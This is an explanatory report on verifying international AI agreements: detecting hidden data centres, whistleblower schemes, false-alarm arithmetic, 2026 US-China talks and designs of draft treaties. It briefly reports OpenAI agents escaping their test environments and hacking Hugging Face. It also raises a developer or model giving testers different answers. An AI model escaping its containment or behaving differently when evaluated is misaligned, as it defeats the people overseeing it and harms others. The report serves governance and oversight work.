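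Testing products sold to the public would be easier but miss any model a company or an army kept for its own use. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them different answers. An employee who knows of a stronger, unreleased model could tell the body more than any number of tests on the public ones.

### Looking for undeclared sites

To find undeclared sites, the body would have to look for physical traces, such as heavy power use. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so a site with 100,000 would draw about 100 megawatts day and night, roughly the average consumption of 80,000 American homes. The H100 dates from 2022, and the same number of newer chips would generally draw more.

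A site this large is hard to overlook because it needs a substantial power supply and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. But the program did not have to identify which data centres were used for AI, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that imagery can show this. The result comes from a single study with a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of what satellites can find assumes that nobody is deliberately hiding anything.

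Electricity records could narrow the search, because most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's consumption hardly changes. But cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, and the US government has counted 137 of them in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. The body would also have to get the records from electricity companies, and a government with a secret site could tell the companies to withhold or falsify them.

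Smaller sites are much harder to find. At about 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100 chips a site may have no distinctive features. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state would struggle to hide 100,000 chips in one place, but that the body could not rule it out, and could be less sure about 10,000.

The problem will grow as developers learn to do more with fewer chips and to train one model across many small sites. The draft treaty on artificial superintelligence would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. A group that size is about 600 times smaller than the sites satellites can find reliably. To find sites that small, the body would have to rely on its count of the world's chips, intelligence from governments, or someone who knew about the site.

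### Whistleblowers and interviews

Human sources would be even more important if an agreement banned certain kinds of research. A few people working on a forbidden training method may need so little computing power that nobody outside their laboratory would notice. Larger projects involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A secret data centre would also need builders, electricians, guards and suppliers.

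Baker and colleagues describe a programme that would make it safer for such people to talk. All the relevant staff would regularly visit an office guarded by the verification body, and every visit would last the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Each employee could also read the parts of the company's declaration about their own work. An engineer who knew nothing about a secret project might still notice that the declaration gave the wrong number of chips for an ordinary one.

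Rewards and an offer of asylum might persuade more people to come forward. The US financial regulator awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Rewards also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the report. The US government supports financial whistleblowers, but a government running a secret AI project could choose loyal staff, tell each of them very little and threaten their families. Baker and colleagues accept that nobody knows how well a whistleblower programme would work against such a state.

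An agreed programme has a political advantage over recruiting informants in secret, because each state would have consented to its employees talking to the body. UN peacekeepers have to ask for such consent when they may already suspect the host state, but an AI agreement could get it before anyone was under suspicion.

Inspectors could also interview staff who did not want to reveal anything. People who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another when inspectors question them separately about small details. The state would worry that inspectors might ask about trade secrets or military work, so the two sides would have to agree on which subjects were permitted. Baker and colleagues note that reliable lie detectors would make interviews much more useful, but advise against developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

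All these methods lose value as AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a project is doing. Managers, builders and maintenance workers would probably remain, but a maintenance worker may know only that a building is full of chips.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even good methods produce many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose the body watches 400 large sites and two of them are breaking the agreement. Both numbers are invented, though Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Suppose also that the body's first screen, perhaps a check of satellite images against declarations, catches 95 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent sites. Many people would call this screen "95 per cent accurate". On average it will flag 1.9 of the two guilty sites and 19.9 of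 the 398 innocent ones, so only about 9 per cent of its flags will be right.

The body could screen the flagged sites again using different evidence, such as chip sales records. If this screen catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent sites, about 63 per cent of the remaining flags will be right.

| | Guilty sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of flags that are right |
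|---|---|---|---|
| First screen alone | 1.9 | 19.9 | 9% |
| Both screens, with independent errors | 1.7 | 1.0 | 63% |
| Both screens, if the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 1.7 | 10.0 | 15% |

The last row shows how much depends on the screens making different mistakes. Electricity records and thermal images, for example, could both wrongly flag the same cryptocurrency mine. Intelligence from two governments may also contain the same mistake if both got it from one informant.

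Adding a screen also lets more violators escape. With both screens in use, the body has about a 27 per cent chance of missing at least one of the two guilty sites. It could loosen the screens to catch more, but would then flag more innocent sites. Choosing the balance is a political decision. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that would have needed the inspections.

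The share of correct flags also depends on how many sites are in violation, which the body would not know. If 20 of the 400 sites were guilty instead of two, half of the first screen's flags would be right. Two governments could therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about the same flag. One that already suspected widespread cheating could think a violation as likely as not, while a more trusting one thought it improbable.

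For these reasons the body should question a state privately before accusing it. If it announced every result of the first screen, it would accuse about ten innocent sites for each guilty one, and members would soon stop believing it or letting it in. Even after two independent screens, more than a third of its accusations would be wrong. A private question lets an innocent operator settle the matter with an electricity contract or a short visit, before its government has committed itself to a public denial. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar order, in which the body would first ask for clarification, then investigate the site, then ask for more intrusive access, and only in extreme cases demand that the state switch off its chips during the inquiry.

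Asking for an explanation first gives a guilty state time to hide the evidence. The body could reduce this risk by requesting a visit along with the explanation, setting a short deadline and watching the site by satellite in the meantime. A state would struggle to remove 100,000 chips in a few days without anyone noticing. It could empty a small site much faster, so the body might have to ask for access to small sites before explaining why.

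## Who would hold the intelligence under proposed AI agreements

A verification body can question a state about a suspicious building only if someone tells it about the building or lets it look. Governments have not yet agreed to do either for AI. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, and several other governments had called for common rules. Researchers have drafted full agreements, but these drafts differ on whether national agencies or an international staff should hold the evidence.

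### Diplomacy in 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can expect to learn similar things about the United States, so even safety talks involve some tradeoff between transparency and security.

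On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first dialogue on AI during this round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, he and Donald Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump prefers that name for AI (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*,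 2026).

Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release. On 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next round of talks as due that month. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

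Neither government has said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel works only if the government that had the accident chooses to report it. The channel could help both sides in an emergency, but it would not expose a government that wanted to hide something.

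The UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes growing calls to slow the development of the most advanced models, some from within the industry. Anthropic head Dario Amodei asked for evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess such models. OpenAI head Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for sharing newly discovered vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

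Governments at the Security Council meeting disagreed about who should govern AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed any "new global governance structure", while Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027 (Borenstein and Peltz (2026), *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). France wanted states to write rules together within the UN, and China called for closer international cooperation. Russia's delegate said that each state should decide its own controls (Shang and Tan (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). The United States and Russia both resisted international control, and as permanent members, either could veto a Council mandate for inspectors.

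The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. António Guterres, the secretary-general, said in November that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). In September the panel described how a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments two months earlier and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel assesses evidence but does not carry out inspections. It could study this incident because the agents had attacked another company, but it might never learn of an accident that stayed inside a developer's own network.

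### Three ways to divide the work

An agreement that went beyond warnings and scientific reports would need a rule about who keeps the evidence of cheating. Existing treaties offer three models.

| Design | Who holds the intelligence | Who judges compliance | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| States keep their own | National agencies | Each government for itself | The INF and START treaties |
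| A secretariat receives and checks it | National agencies, which pass some of it to the secretariat | A board of member states | The IAEA's handling of tips |
| A secretariat collects its own | The secretariat, and any members it shares the data with | Member states | The nuclear test ban network |

A real agreement could mix these, as the IAEA does when it checks tips against its own samples.

### A draft agreement run by two governments

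The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, leaves most of the intelligence with states. In it, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, propose banning any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations and requiring approval for runs above 10²², an amount of computation that 16 H100 chips could complete in about a week. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and offer the text as an example for negotiators to revise.

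Article III of the agreement proposed by Scher and his colleagues creates an Executive Council whose first two members are the United States and China. The Council appoints and can dismiss the director-general of a Coalition Technical Body, and it approves challenge inspections. It can take new initiatives only by consensus, and either government can veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and his colleagues write that the Council "emulates" the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safeguards. But that board has 35 members, and it found Iran in non-compliance in 2025 over the objections of Russia and China.

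Scher and his colleagues say they want their proposed agreement to give each side the assurance it needs without hampering the intelligence work it already does. Under Article X, governments would watch one another with their own intelligence services. An Information Consolidation division in the technical body would receive and protect the intelligence they share, and coordinate their work. Under Article IV, a state that discovers a forbidden training run would have to report it, but it could probably keep a mere suspicion to itself.

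Suppose French intelligence finds an unregistered data centre in China. France can tell the technical body, but a challenge inspection needs the Executive Council's approval. As Article III is worded, China could block the inspection, and the United States could block one at a site in Texas. If the site were in Brazil, China and the United States could approve an inspection that Brazil opposed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no single member can veto an inspection. The AI council may show sensitive material to other states and let them join its discussions, but it chooses which states, so France might never learn whether the United States already knew about the site.

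Article II of the draft also extends the definition of national technical means beyond satellites to aerial, signals and thermal collection and "cyber" capabilities. The promise not to interfere with such means works for satellites because a camera in orbit cannot take anything from the missile silo it photographs, but a hacker who can see what a data centre is computing may also be able to steal the model or damage it. Article X limits collection to methods consistent with international law, but states disagree about how that law applies to hacking. If a company repaired a security flaw, its government could be accused of obstructing verification. Negotiators could avoid this by removing "cyber" from the definition.

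### What the two governments would see

The American and Chinese governments would also have privileged access to everyone else's AI work. Suppose an Indian company wants to train a model with 10²³ operations. India has to report the plan and give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the data centre to check that the code uses only approved techniques, and decide whether to give written permission. Either country can refuse. The inspectors may not take away data or storage devices, and the system logs access to the data. But the technical body shares information about declared training runs with the American and Chinese governments, and the draft agreement does not give Indian inspectors the same power over a run in California or Shenzhen.

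Article V requires every state to register the location, type and number of chips in any group more powerful than 16 H100s. States must do this within 120 days and update the list at least every 90 days. They must also gather the chips in facilities that inspectors can reach quickly. Scher and his colleagues explain that chips gathered in a few places are easier to watch, and easier to disable if their owner breaks the agreement. Article VII allows devices that would let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely when it cannot verify compliance.

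Iran complained that its enemies could use nuclear inspectors' reports to choose targets. Under this agreement, the plan would include knowing where to strike. The threat might deter a government from cheating, but it would also give a government that had no intention of cheating a reason to keep some chips off the register. The two states on the Council would have much less to fear from remote deactivation, because each could veto its use.

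The rules on human sources have similar problems. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers and place auditors in organisations that might do forbidden research. A researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An observer could stop a foreign officer from bullying or recruiting the researcher, but few people would reveal a secret project in front of their own government.

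Article X promises protection and incentives to whistleblowers who report violations in good faith to the coalition "or a Party". It covers public officials as well as company staff, so a Chinese official who told the CIA about a hidden data centre would seem to qualify, as would an American official who told China's security ministry. Most governments would call this treason. They would be more likely to accept a rule that protected only reports to the technical body, although whistleblowers would then have to trust an organisation that answers to both the American and Chinese governments.

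Scher and his colleagues have sound reasons for giving two governments so much power. No agreement can work without the United States and China, neither will rely on a foreigner's word about the other, and two members can respond to an emergency faster than 35 can. Other states may also join the Council later. But the arrangement offers little protection if the two governments agree to ignore each other's violations. For instance, both might want to exempt a military project, and no other member could force an inspection.

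Other states might join anyway, because the draft generally denies AI chips to countries that stay out. Their membership would then be weak evidence that they accepted the system as legitimate. A government that admits inspectors because it needs the chips may stop cooperating as soon as it can make its own.

### An AI agency on the IAEA model

An agency with a broad membership would address some of these complaints. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. Researchers, including Krawec, have since compared the IAEA's methods with what inspectors could do for AI. If such an agency handled tips as the IAEA does, its staff would check each one against the chip register and other evidence before reporting to a board of many governments.

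India or Brazil would then hear about a suspicious site from the agency rather than from the accuser. The agency could also reject false evidence, as the IAEA did with the documents about uranium from Niger. But it might find it harder than the IAEA did to check a tip against an independent source. Many states supplied intelligence about Iran, but the two governments likely to know most about secret AI data centres are also each other's main suspects. The agency would hear about China mostly from the United States and its allies, and about the United States mostly from China, and few other governments could confirm either account.

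Secrecy rules would add to the difficulty. Scher and his colleagues note that intelligence services commonly forbid a recipient to share information without the originator's permission, possibly even with a body that oversees the recipient. An agency bound by this rule might be unable to tell its own board why it suspected a state. The board would then have to trust the agency's director and, through the director, the government that supplied the tip.

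A supplier of intelligence could misuse such an agency by choosing when to share what it knew, much as Israel released Iran's nuclear archive in stages. In AI the motive might be commercial as well as military. A government could report a suspicion about a foreign company shortly before the company released a competing product, and the inspection might delay the release even if the inspectors found nothing. The agency could reduce this danger by requiring some evidence of its own before interrupting a company's work.

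The agency would know least about violations that no well-informed government wanted to expose. The United States might not report an ally's secret project, and China might not report a partner's. A state aligned with neither country could reasonably ask whether the agency was investigating the worst violations or only those a major power had reported.

### A secretariat with its own sources

A secretariat could rely less on tips if it counted chips at the factory, put meters in declared data centres and bought satellite images. It could also run a protected office for whistleblowers like the one Baker and colleagues propose. None of this requires clandestine collection, because the states would agree to it in advance.

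Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that would also limit how many secrets the secretariat had to hold, because only the results of agreed tests would leave the building. But it would test only the models and records that somebody submits, so the secretariat would still need another way to look for hidden sites.

The secretariat would have to hire experts from the countries it was watching. Scher and his colleagues count 2,708 named contributors to six leading models, all from American or Chinese companies: GPT-5, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. Recruits from these companies would understand what they were inspecting, but some might hope to go back. Harack and colleagues suggest barring human assessors from returning for several years. A similar ban here would protect secrets but make the jobs harder to fill. Borrowing staff from companies or governments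 would be quicker but would risk repeating what happened at UNSCOM.

Inspectors would also depend on places other than the United States and China. TSMC's factory records would be essential, but Taiwan does not belong to most international organisations, and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and his colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States, and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips. The precedent is useful, but the stakes would be higher because China's government could learn a great deal from the records about the industry on which American AI companies depend.

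States outside the leading pair would probably prefer a secretariat with its own sources, especially if it gave every member equal access to its data, as the test ban organisation does. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, told the General Assembly in September that countries should be able to audit AI models themselves instead of relying on a few private companies, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). But equal access to a chip register would show every member, including hostile ones, where the others kept their most valuable computers. The secretariat might have to share its findings with all members but withhold the exact locations from almost all of them, so most would have to trust the findings without being able to check them.

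The United States is likely to object most. Trump told the same assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. A secretariat that could collect information in American data centres without depending on American agencies would come close to what he rejected.

### How AI secrets differ from weapons secrets

Managed access works in chemical plants because inspectors can usually check for weapons without learning the company's recipe. This may be harder for AI inspectors. The draft agreement requires them to confirm that a training run uses only approved techniques, so they have to examine the code, which contains much of the training method the developer wants to protect.

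An inspector could also take away valuable knowledge without copying a file. Scher and his colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A specialist could remember the main idea behind such an advance and explain it to a former employer in an afternoon, and rules against removing storage devices would not prevent this.

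These fears already affect diplomacy. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists accusations of AI theft among the obstacles to cooperation between the two countries. An American company that suspected Chinese rivals of copying its models would strongly resist showing its code to a Chinese inspector, whatever the inspector promised. A Chinese company would have the same concern about an American inspector with ties to Silicon Valley.

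Inspectors' findings could also have direct military value. If a test showed that a model could break into a widely used computer system, readers of the report would learn that the system had a weakness. Altman's proposal for secure channels to share vulnerabilities assumes that the recipients will repair them. But most of the governments that would receive a verification body's reports have intelligence services, which might prefer to exploit the vulnerabilities first.

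Chip records present another conflict. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and a complete register with serial numbers would help it identify smuggled chips. China would therefore have a reason to hide these chips even if it used them only for permitted work. The September talks avoided this subject, but negotiators would have to address it in an agreement that required a count of all large groups of chips. They could offer an amnesty for chips that states declared by a certain date, or forbid the use of the register to enforce export controls. The American government would have to persuade Congress to accept either.

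### Checking without an international body

The United States and China could avoid many of these problems by checking each other and leaving everyone else out. Each has large intelligence services and trusts them more than it would trust an international staff. Each could send its own inspectors, assess the evidence it collected and decide whether the other had cheated. Fewer people would see company secrets, and no third government could leak them or delay an inspection. The arrangement would also suit a US administration that is willing to talk to China but opposes global governance.

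Cold War treaties show how intrusive such checking can become. As Scher and his colleagues recount, the INF Treaty allowed 13 years of inspections at certain missile sites. Without entering the plant, inspectors could continuously watch the gates, weigh large vehicles and sometimes x-ray them. Under START I, each side carried out on-site inspections and shared almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the equipment needed to play it back. Monitors outside a data centre could measure power, heat and network traffic, but they would probably need devices or people inside to rule out forbidden training.

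Reciprocity would discourage misuse between two states with comparable AI industries, because each would have something to lose if the arrangement ended. If American inspectors used their access to steal designs, China could expel them, and its own inspectors might steal American designs in return. If either government stopped admitting inspectors, the other could do the same the next day. Iran cannot deter misuse this way, because it cannot inspect the countries that accuse it.

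*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what the United States and China could check together. Its twelve Chinese and Western authors recommend turning broad goals into concrete, testable claims. For example, "China develops AI safely" is too vague to verify, but inspectors could check whether a particular data centre did any training above the limit in March. A narrow claim also reduces how much secret information inspectors need.

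Shih and colleagues describe three approaches that could work together, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and discuss how the countries could develop verification technology that both trust. A proof that each government could check on its own computers would leave an international body little intelligence to hold. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods are at different stages of development, and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and consultation with officials and companies.

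With bilateral checking, nobody else can help when the two governments disagree. If the United States announced that China had broken the agreement, other states would have to decide which government to believe. In the dispute over Lop Nur, they could at least look at the test ban network's recordings. Bilateral agreements also depend on the relationship they are meant to stabilise, and the ABM and INF treaties left no permanent organisation to continue the checking.

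Restraint by the United States and China alone would also not control AI elsewhere for long. In 2025 Scher and his colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the researchers expected the next competitor to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Washington and Beijing would therefore have to ask other countries to accept limits those countries had not helped write, based on evidence they could not see. France and India would have good reason to demand inspections of the United States and China in return.

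Still, bilateral checking is the easiest of these arrangements to begin, and it could start with the incident channel. Each government could compare the other's warnings with its own intelligence. If American agencies learned of a serious accident in a Chinese laboratory and China had sent no warning, Washington would know how far to trust the channel. China could test the United States the same way. Countries without such agencies would learn of the accident only if one of the two governments told them.
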